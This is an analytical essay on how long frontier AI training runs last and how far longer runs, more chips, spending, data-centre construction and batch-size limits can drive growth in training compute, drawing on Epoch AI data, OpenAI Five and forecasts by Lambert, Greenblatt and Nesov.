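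The formula mainly leaves out better base models. It counts a month of RL the same as a month of pre-training, but RL has to work with whatever the base model can already do. A rival that starts later can pre-train a larger base model on better chips, with a newer architecture. It can also use the latest tasks and reward rules, since these are data and programs that work with more than one model. The older run keeps the benefit of the compute it has already used, but new RL methods don't give it a lasting advantage.

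The formula also assumes that RL keeps improving the model at a steady rate, but Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that returns to more RL compute are poor. The formula leaves out the drawbacks of changing methods mid-run, which can be serious.

### The ten-month run that lost to a fresh start

Well before anyone used RL to train language models to reason, OpenAI tried a long RL run and changed its methods along the way. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. The run lasted almost ten months, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but because of restarts and reversals, only about 180 days of training went into the final system. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions nine days before the run ended.

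During those months the team changed the rewards, the information the system received, the actions available to it and the network itself. They made more than twenty such changes, each of which they called "surgery". Where possible, they built the new network to behave exactly like the old one at first, then trained it to use what they had added. They moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. They roughly estimated that starting again after every major change would have taken 40 months.

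The team later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final set-up. Rerun used about 20% of OpenAI Five's training compute and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Something in OpenAI Five's training history had apparently held it back, even though it had received the same improvements.

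This is close to what the nine-month argument predicts, since a run that started later with better methods won using far less compute. But Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have trained Rerun at the beginning, because the final set-up was based on lessons from the long run. In Epoch AI's model, better methods arrive at the same rate whether or not a developer trains anything. A developer that learns mainly from its own large runs can't just wait for those lessons, although it may be able to learn some of them from smaller experiments or from competitors.

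Restarting also took unusually little compute for OpenAI, because the Dota network had only 159 million parameters and no pre-training stage, so only RL had to be repeated. A language-model developer that throws away its base model also loses the pre-training, but it can instead keep the base model and repeat only RL, using better methods from the first step. The same base model can be reused several times. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes o1 as the result of OpenAI running RL on GPT-4o, which it had already released. Reusing a base model therefore doesn't require one unbroken RL run, and after Rerun it isn't obvious that an unbroken run is better.

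### Faster feedback

Lambert also gives a practical reason to prefer continued RL. Developers used to have to finish pre-training before they could apply post-training and see how good the model was. Post-training could also be long and unpredictable. Lambert cites the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, new base models that needed so much post-training that their final quality and completion dates were hard to predict.

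A developer that continues an RL run starts with a model that already works. It can test a checkpoint after a few weeks, release it if it is good enough, and adjust the rewards if users find a fault. A three-week cycle would allow 13 rounds of this in nine months, while a pre-training run of the same length would produce one finished base model. Similarly, Berner and colleagues could judge each experimental change to OpenAI Five much faster because surgery kept a highly skilled system available at all times.

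This matters more when methods improve quickly. If useful ideas appear every month, a developer wants to try them on a strong model soon, and a model halfway through pre-training is poorly suited to testing a new way of rewarding long coding tasks.

The wait can be shorter than a full pre-training run, though, because the developer can watch the loss fall from the first day and try post-training on early checkpoints. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), researchers pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised the share of school-level mathematics problems solved on a single try from about 2% to about 18%. From around 10 billion tokens of pre-training onward, RL alone did as well on this measure as the usual fine-tuning followed by RL.

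Before 10 billion tokens of pre-training, RL brought no improvement with some random seeds. On harder, competition-level mathematics, RL on the pre-training checkpoints helped but never matched the usual sequence. A developer could therefore use early RL to learn something about a new base model long before it was finished, but perhaps least about the difficult tasks that matter most for a leading model.

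A developer can also pre-train its next base model while RL continues on the current one. The two then share a limited supply of chips. RL's faster feedback is a reason to give it more of them in the short run, but it doesn't make an old base model as good as a new one.

### Why fast progress could shorten runs instead

Ryan Greenblatt drew nearly the opposite conclusion from fast progress. In Redwood Research's May 2025 overview, he expected training runs to get a bit shorter, if anything, because methods had recently been improving faster, particularly in RL and reasoning. Faster progress increases the drawback of a long run, which he describes as "algorithmic progress which doesn't make it into the run".

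That loss is the term (1 − φ) × *g_S* in the formula. Lambert's forecast makes most sense if φ is high, so that new methods make it into the run, and Greenblatt's if φ is low. They could agree about how fast methods are improving and still disagree about how long to train.

Greenblatt guessed that better methods were worth about a 4.5-fold increase in compute each year on practical tasks, compared with the threefold increase that Epoch AI found for predicting text. At Greenblatt's rate, the optimum falls from 8.6 to 6.7 months if none of that progress can reach a model in training. If everything beyond the threefold rate comes from RL and other methods that a developer can adopt late, then φ, the share of progress that can be adopted late, is about 27%, and the optimum in the simple formula stays at 8.6 months. Any higher share makes it longer. In the stricter version, the developer has to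 be able to adopt about half of all progress late just to stay at 8.6 months.

Nobody seems to have measured φ, but some kinds of progress clearly travel better than others.

| Improvement | Can a model already in RL benefit? |
|---|---|
| New network architecture | Rarely; it usually needs new pre-training |
| Better pre-training text | Partly, by returning the model to pre-training |
| Faster training software | Yes, from that day on |
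| Better RL algorithms | Mostly, sometimes after a reset |
| New tasks and reward rules | Yes |
| Better software around a finished model | Yes, at any time |

Ai2's improvements to its training software are an example of progress that an existing run could use. Between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2 raised the speed of its RL system from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second by scheduling the attempts better and updating the model while attempts were still in progress. These changes didn't depend on a new base model. They would have sped up the rest of a run but not the part already completed, so they fit the stricter formula.

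The steady arrival of new tasks may be the best argument for Lambert's side. In 2025 Greenblatt thought a shortage of useful RL tasks was limiting developers more than a shortage of compute. If tasks arrive month by month, a developer can start training with the ones it has and add the rest later, much as it can add newly bought chips.

The balance can also shift over time. When Lambert and Greenblatt wrote, RL was producing much of the visible progress, and RL improvements are the easiest kind to add to an existing run. OpenAI's pre-training losses have fallen faster since early 2026. If much of that speedup comes from methods that a developer must choose before pre-training, φ has probably fallen, at least at OpenAI. Greenblatt's reading would then fit late 2026 better than it fitted 2025, and a developer that continued RL on an old base model instead of training a new one would miss some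 of the fastest progress.

### Longer tasks and slower steps

Greenblatt adds the caveat that RL on longer tasks may need more time per step, which could lengthen runs, although he did not expect this to happen in the short term.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* considered a model with 2 trillion parameters. It would generate about 40 tokens a second, so an attempt of 50,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes, and three months would allow only about 6,400 reinforcement learning steps.

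According to Interconnects, RL on mathematics and coding used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in 2025, and people were discussing future tasks that would use one million to 100 million tokens. At the same speed, an attempt of one million tokens would take about seven hours, so a three-month run could fit a little over 300 steps. An attempt of 100 million tokens would take 29 days. More chips let the model make more attempts at once but do much less to shorten each attempt, because the model produces its tokens in order.

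Developers can reduce the waiting by updating the model before every attempt has finished. OpenAI did this with Dota, where a game could take up to two hours to simulate. Its system sent back data after about every 30 seconds of play instead of at the end of the game. But the data then come from a slightly older version of the model. In OpenAI's tests, a lag of about eight versions, or only a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. Lambert thinks developers will need algorithms that cope much better with data from older versions if they want to train on very long tasks, and is mildly pessimistic about whether such training will work well.

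Adopting new methods mid-run lengthens runs by making long ones less wasteful. Slow steps also lengthen runs, because a short run would end before the model has had enough rounds of practice. A developer might then train for longer than the formula recommends and accept the waste, even if φ does not rise.

### Longer training without more pre-training

Longer RL runs would extend a model's total training time, but they wouldn't necessarily keep pre-training compute growing. Lambert predicts fewer pre-training runs, and Karpathy wrote that in 2025 RL used up compute that developers had intended for pre-training. Extended RL could therefore slow the growth of pre-training compute by using chips that would otherwise train the next base model.

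Total training compute would rise, but proportionally less than training time. In the LessWrong example, RL uses about 12% of the chips' peak speed, compared with about 40% for pre-training. If a developer added nine months of RL to three months of pre-training on the same chips, training would take four times as long. Pre-training compute would stay the same, and total training compute would be only 1.9 times as large.

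The length of RL runs will matter more for total compute once RL fills the available chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace of RL scaling for only one to two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. After that, a developer that wants more RL compute has to find more chips, use them better or train for longer. Training for longer adds to growth only while runs keep getting longer. For longer runs to keep contributing 1.4-fold growth a year, a nine-month RL run would have to grow to more than two years within three years.

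## The argument that more chips can replace longer runs

A developer that never lengthens its runs can still increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips, or a higher share of the chips' peak speed. To keep compute growing fivefold a year, it has to find a further factor of 1.4 every year on top of the usual 3.6-fold growth. Whether more chips can replace longer runs depends on where that extra factor comes from and how long it can last.

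### How fast the supply of chips is growing

In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (June 2025), Epoch AI wrote that developers could build larger clusters faster or spread one run over several clusters. But it estimated that the computing power behind leading runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of NVIDIA chips was growing 2.3-fold. Leading runs can outgrow the stock only by taking a larger share of it, which can't go on indefinitely.

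The 2.4-fold estimate is probably too low. Multiplied by 1.4 for longer runs, it gives 3.4, well short of the 4.8-fold annual growth in training compute that the same analysis reports. Epoch AI also divided training compute by run length for 19 models where both were known, and found that the computing power in use grew 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.3 to 4.3. That fits better, since 3.2 × 1.4 is 4.5. The 2.4-fold estimate is close to the growth of AI supercomputers in general. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of these systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their cost and power needs doubled every year.

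The supply figure also needs updating, because Google and Amazon now design many of the chips.

| What is growing | Yearly factor | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of NVIDIA chips | 2.3 | since 2019 |
| World stock of AI chips, all major designers | 3.3 | since 2022 |
| World computing capacity | 2.6 | one year, reported November 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | since 2024 |
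| OpenAI's computing power | about 4 | 2023 to 2025 |

All five are estimates by Epoch AI, which published the figures for NVIDIA's chips, all designers and quarterly sales separately. Future growth in the stock depends mostly on sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate, because chips from earlier years make up less and less of it. The 2.6-fold growth in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* suggests that this has nearly happened. Sales growth could speed up again, because the October figures include none of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips and the computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

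At constant run length, a leading run that keeps the same share of the world's chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. To stay on the fivefold trend, it would have to double that share every year. The world's AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of roughly 16 million H100s, and 2.6-fold growth would bring that to about 42 million by the end of 2026. A run that filled the largest data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, would use between 3% and 4% of that total. If the leading run's share then doubled every year, it would exceed half of the world's AI chips in four years.

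### A larger share for one run

A training run can use a larger share of the world's chips if its developer acquires a larger share or devotes more of its own chips to the run. Both can still increase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

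In late 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute was still rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing per dollar also improved 1.35-fold a year, Anthropic's computing power would grow about 5.4-fold a year and OpenAI's about fourfold. Anthropic could then stay on the fivefold trend without longer runs, and OpenAI would need only a further 1.25-fold a year. These estimates are somewhat high for 2026, though, because the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

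Developers could also move chips from research into the final training run, the one that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimates of the cost of these runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. The final runs accounted for a minority of that spending, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

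| Company | Research spending on compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If OpenAI raised its share from 9.6% to MiniMax's 22.6%, its final runs could grow 2.4-fold with no new chips. That would supply the missing factor of 1.4 a year for two and a half years, and a share of 50% would supply it for almost five years. The actual increase may be smaller, because final runs use their chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is already higher than their share of the money. But the shares cover all of a company's final runs, so a developer could also make its largest run bigger by concentrating its compute on fewer models.

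Many better methods come from experiments, so a developer that cuts them to enlarge its final run may lose in algorithmic progress what it gains in FLOP. Slower progress in methods would also lengthen the optimal run, which would somewhat reduce the need to replace longer runs with more chips. Serving customers also requires the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A company with paying users waiting therefore has a strong reason not to move chips into training.

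### Nesov's projection and the limit on spending

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, projects the size of training systems from their cost. He starts with the systems behind GPT-4 and the leading models of 2024, then adds the data centre under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

| Year | System | Peak speed, 16-bit (FLOP per second) | Cost | Compute of one run (FLOP) |
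|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

In Nesov's estimates, peak speed grows about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. He assumes runs of about 3.5 months, so none of this growth comes from longer training. His rate is almost the same as the 3.6-fold a year that remains of the fivefold trend without longer runs. The projection therefore supports the claim that pre-training compute can keep growing fast at constant run length, but it gives no sign of the extra 1.4-fold a year needed to replace longer runs.

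Cost limits how long this growth can last. In this projection, the cost of a single system rises 2.35-fold a year and would reach $770 billion by 2030. Nesov thinks nobody will pay that much unless AI has passed some major threshold of capability. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

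Commenters agreed that a slowdown was coming but disputed its size. One expected competition to remove most of NVIDIA's profit margin, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that this saving would happen only once, and that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter multiplied growth in hardware efficiency, in chip production and in the share of chips used for one run, and estimated that compute per run would grow about 3.4-fold a year in the near future. After the slowdown, chip production would keep growing while the share stayed constant, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. At that rate the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold assumes flat spending, while this commenter assumes that chip production still grows by 30% a year, so they disagree mainly about future spending.

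The money for more chips has kept coming so far. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company projects $121 billion by 2028. Because OpenAI mostly rents its compute, it could spread the cost of a $140 billion training system over several years. An owner recovering that cost over four years would charge about $35 billion a year before electricity and profit, which is under a third of the projected budget.

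The wider industry has less room to increase spending. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June finding that investment by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. An August analysis there, based on Anthropic's expansion, still concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing becomes harder once the leading developers already use most of the world's chips, because Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, which is hard to imagine unless AI has by then made the economy grow much faster.

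Nesov also expects a shortage of text. Many leading models are "sparse", meaning that each token uses only a small part of the model, and he estimates that very sparse ones may train best on about 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens. Two model families released in 2025 used 36 and 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times does little harm, but Nesov doubts that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times would work well. Neither more chips nor longer runs would fix this shortage, so a developer without enough text has to use its FLOP on something else, such as video or reinforcement learning.

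### Whether larger clusters take longer to build

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for what it buys. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated lead times for different levels of investment, measured from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
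| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. This slows growth because investors pay for one stage at a time and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next, so a longer stage delays that decision. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year, a pace that leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 because the delays of successive stages add up.

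The essay allows for exceptions. xAI built the first phase of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. Better measures of a model's economic value could let investors decide before it is deployed, and governments could speed up construction. Lead times also affect a developer's total stock of chips more directly than they affect its largest run. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the stock slowed, as developers gave a larger share of their chips to training.

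### What developers had built by late 2026

Construction has gone faster than the lead-time argument suggests. Colossus began with about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Its successor, Colossus 2, is the site with 1.5 million, a 15-fold increase in a little over two years, or about 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, the lower end of what the essay expected for projects of this size.

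Forecasts for individual sites have shifted in both directions. The essay forecast that Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now projects 1.6 gigawatts in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has slipped from full operation by September 2027, as forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), to the second quarter of 2028, according to the November 2026 estimate.

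Nesov's system for 2026 more or less exists. In June, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s on 1 November, compared with the 1.1 million that Nesov's figures imply. By November the site could supply about 824 megawatts to its computing equipment. But a site that doesn't have all its chips until November can't finish a 3.5-month run on all of them before 2027, so models released in 2026 may use less compute than his table shows.

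Neither check settles the longer forecasts. Growth in OpenAI's spending has risen from 2.2-fold to threefold since the essay appeared, but new chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, so those constraints may not show for some years. One of Nesov's commenters expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

The largest single sites will grow more slowly over the next year. Epoch AI expects no data centre to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should then reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If a run used all of Colossus 2 in November 2026, a run of the same length with five times the compute a year later would need 7.5 million H100-equivalents, about twice Hyperion's capacity. Nesov's system for 2028 would need 15 million, or four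 sites the size of Hyperion. Developers would have to link sites to keep to either schedule.

It is unclear how often developers already train a model across several data centre campuses. In its June 2025 analysis, Epoch AI wrote that Google and OpenAI had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. A year later, it described linking several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the scale of the leading models. Both statements can be true if the clusters used for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were in buildings close together.

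The simplest way to link two distant sites is to keep a full copy of the model at each. Each site processes its own share of the text, and the two then exchange the adjustments they have calculated so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, each site must send about 2 terabytes to the other per training step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the link must carry 0.1 terabytes per second in each direction, about a thirtieth of the rate at which a single H100 reads its own memory. This traffic looks manageable. A harder problem is the limit on how much work one training step can usefully contain, since both sites are working on the same step.

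### Why chips cannot fully replace time

Training is a sequence of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, average the adjustments calculated from it, and update the model once. The next step can't begin until that update is complete. A developer with more chips can enlarge the batch, but this only makes the average less noisy, and beyond some point the average is already accurate enough that a larger batch helps little.

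*Data movement limits to frontier model training*, by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, uses a formula from earlier research for this effect. If *b* is the batch size, the improvement from one step is

Δ*L* = Δ*L*_max / (1 + *b*_noise/*b*)

where Δ*L*_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and *b*_noise, the noise scale, is the batch size that achieves half of it. It follows that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1 + *b*_noise/*b*, and the total compute to 1 + *b*/*b*_noise. If every step takes the same time and chips increase in line with the batch, the exchange rate between chips and time looks like this.

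| Batch size relative to *b*_noise | Relative number of chips | Training time (shortest possible = 1) | Compute (least possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.25 | 5.0 |

Quadrupling the number of chips from one unit to four cuts training time by 60%. Quadrupling it again cuts training time by less than 40% and wastes most of the added compute. So chips are a good substitute for time only when batches are small.

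Larger runs can use larger batches because it takes more text to reveal a better model's remaining mistakes. However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive that the useful batch size grows only with about the sixth root of training compute. Under the usual rule that model size and the amount of text grow in proportion, the text grows with the square root of compute. The number of steps is the amount of text divided by the batch size, so it grows with about the cube root. A run with 1,000 times the compute therefore needs about ten times as many steps. To finish in the same three months, it must complete each step in a tenth of the time, even though the model is about 30 times as large.

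Splitting the work among more chips makes each step harder to speed up. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes *n*³ multiplications but requires moving only about 3*n*² numbers. If a developer halves *n* by cutting the work into smaller pieces, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in 8-bit format in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so with tables of fewer than roughly 900 rows, it is idle part of the time while data arrives. Traffic between chips causes similar delays, and every signal takes a minimum time to arrive, however little data it carries.

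These delays make a three-month run on H100s inefficient above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that this threshold would rise to about 10³⁰ if the whole cluster used the fastest links, which at the time connected only small groups of chips. Near 10³¹, the minimum signal times alone would prevent the run from finishing in three months, however much the developer spent on chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better links could raise the limits by at most a factor of 100. To go further, developers would need methods that make larger batches useful, or models with fewer and wider layers, since the layers also have to be computed one after another.

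The first of these thresholds is now close. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is twenty times that, or less than two years of growth at the old rate of fivefold a year. Colossus 2 could nearly reach it already, because 1.5 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major developers. However, nothing suggests that all of Colossus 2 works on one run.

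Newer hardware has probably raised this threshold towards 10³⁰ FLOP. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems connect 72 chips with fast links, while older systems connected eight, and each chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. A run of a given size can therefore be split into fewer pieces, and more of the traffic stays on fast links. This makes Nesov's run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 more plausible than it would be on H100s. However, larger racks don't increase the useful batch size, and links between distant sites are still much slower than those inside a rack.

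Lengthening a run raises the final limit more than adding any number of chips. If the number of training steps grows with the cube root of compute, and each step has a minimum duration, then the compute of the largest possible run grows with the cube of its duration. Training for nine months instead of three would raise the limit 27-fold, or somewhat less if larger models also have more layers. Developers are still several years of growth away from 10³¹ FLOP, but as they approach it, more chips alone will not make up for shorter runs.

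## What past training runs show about their length

If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would slow only by the amount that longer runs have been adding. Among leading models whose run lengths are public, longer runs added a lot between 2020 and 2023 and almost nothing in the two years after.

### How fast runs have lengthened

Nearly all the evidence comes from Epoch AI's database, and the growth rate of training length depends on which models one counts. Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, found that training length has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010 among notable models, those that were record-setting, widely cited, widely used or historically important. They include image generators, game-playing systems and protein models as well as language models, and many took only a few days to train.

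Run length has grown faster among the largest models. In Epoch AI's set of language models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they were released, run length grew 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across the 38 models released since 2020 that have an estimated run length. Epoch AI found growth of 1.53-fold a year in a separate analysis of 63 models of all kinds that had ranked in the top ten since 2018.

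Each of these figures comes from fitting one constant rate to the whole period, which hides a change around 2023. For each year, the table shows the language model trained with the most compute among those whose run length Epoch AI lists.

| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 days |
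| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| 2025 | Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Run length doubled twice, reached 100 days in 2023 and then stopped growing. An exponential fitted to these six runs still has length growing 1.46-fold a year, because the early rise was steep.

The list contains six runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, all of which lasted between 89 and 104 days. If run length had grown 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days instead of 90. Six runs is a small sample, but the other very large runs fit the same pattern.

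Estimates of individual run lengths are rough. Epoch AI lists 89 days for Llama 3.1, while Meta's own numbers imply 67 to 75. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, reports about 6 million chip-hours for the main run, or 61 days on 4,096 chips, but estimates that a realistic run would take about 90 days with overheads. At a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, run lengths would take about 14 months to rise from 61 to 90 days. Errors of this size are too small to explain a rise from 15 days to 100, but they could hide a modest rise or fall since 2023.

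### Whether longer runs explain a third of compute growth

Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of compute growth. This figure probably comes from the top-ten sample, for which Epoch AI separately estimated growth of 1.69-fold a year in the number of chips, 1.53-fold in run length and 1.41-fold in the speed of each chip.

Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The share of run length is

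ln 1.53 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.425 / 1.294 ≈ 33%.

The number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth and chip speed for about 27%. The growth rates of run length, chip count and chip speed multiply to 3.65-fold a year, but compute in the same sample grew 4.17-fold a year. The figures differ because each estimate is missing different models. Dividing by the logarithm of 4.17 instead of 3.65 lowers run length's share to 30%.

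Epoch AI's other published rates give quite different answers.

| Basis of the calculation | Yearly growth in run length | Yearly growth in compute | Share from longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 12% |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 1.4 | 5 | 21% |
| Actual compute against runs of fixed length | 1.5 (implied) | 4.8 | 26% |
| Top-ten models since 2018 | 1.53 | 3.65 | 33% |
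| Remainder after growth in computing power | 2.0 (implied) | 4.8 | 44% |

The 4.4 in the top row comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. That page also says that longer runs contributed a fourfold increase in compute over about ten years, while total compute grew around fourfold every year. By that count, longer runs' share of the growth is only 10%.

The 26% estimate is based on Epoch AI's finding that computing power grew 3.2-fold a year across 19 models. Training compute grew 4.8-fold a year in the full sample of 42 models, and the remaining 1.5-fold is attributed to longer runs. If growth in training compute is held at 4.8-fold, the share from longer runs could be anywhere from 7% to 47% within the 90% interval for the 3.2-fold figure.

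It isn't clear why only 19 models had known lengths. The analysis that found 1.4-fold growth also used top-five language models since 2020, and it had estimated lengths for 38 of them.

The 44% is the least reliable figure. It is based on the assumption that the computing power behind leading runs grew only 2.4-fold a year and that the rest of the growth in training compute came from longer runs. Any underestimate of the growth in computing power therefore inflates the estimated growth in run length. For 44% to be right, run length would have had to double every year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3's 15 days, Grok 3 would have trained for about 400 days.

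The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Several large language models from 2018 and 2019 had short training runs: four days for BERT-Large, five for RoBERTa and 16 for Megatron-BERT. A trend that starts with such short runs rises more steeply than one that starts later. The estimates also use different samples. In the top-ten analysis, restricting the sample to the top five raised the share of compute growth attributed to the number of chips from 40% to 48%, although Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

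The share of compute growth that came from longer training runs depends heavily on the period measured. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew 68-fold and run length grew 6.3-fold, so longer training supplied 44% of the growth in logarithmic terms. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute grew another 17-fold while run length fell slightly, so all of the growth came from more computing power. From GPT-3 to Grok 3, longer training supplied about 25% of the growth.

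Longer runs probably account for a fifth to a third of the growth in training compute since about 2018 or 2020, and adding chips contributed more. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that compute grew mainly because runs got longer.

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute at the top of the list grew about 4.3-fold a year even though runs did not get longer. That is faster than the 3.6-fold a year expected once runs stop getting longer. But two models are a weak basis for a growth rate, and the supply of chips was unusually favourable. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of chips sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers may therefore not be able to repeat the 4.3-fold growth without longer runs.

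### Runs of 2025 and 2026

There is almost no public evidence about run length for the newest leading models. Epoch AI's list of run lengths ends in July 2025 and has no entry for any Claude model, GPT-4.5 or any version of Gemini after 1.0. Most of the recent runs with known lengths come from smaller developers that publish technical reports.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Meituan trained on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The run used tens of thousands of chips, and training was under way 98.48% of the time without anyone repairing faults by hand. On a much smaller scale, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a 23-day pre-training run on at most 512 older A100 chips.

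| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Pre-training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 days |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 90 days (estimate) |
| LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | not given | under 30 days |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | about 10²⁴ | about 47 days |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | 5.5 × 10²² | 23 days |
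| A.X K2 | 2026 | about 1.6 × 10²⁴ | about 70 days |

These lengths show no upward trend, but only Grok 3's run was among the largest by compute. The others with a listed compute figure used at most a fiftieth as much. The longest run, for LG's EXAONE 4.0, used less than 1% of Grok 3's compute because Grok 3's cluster was about 190 times as fast.

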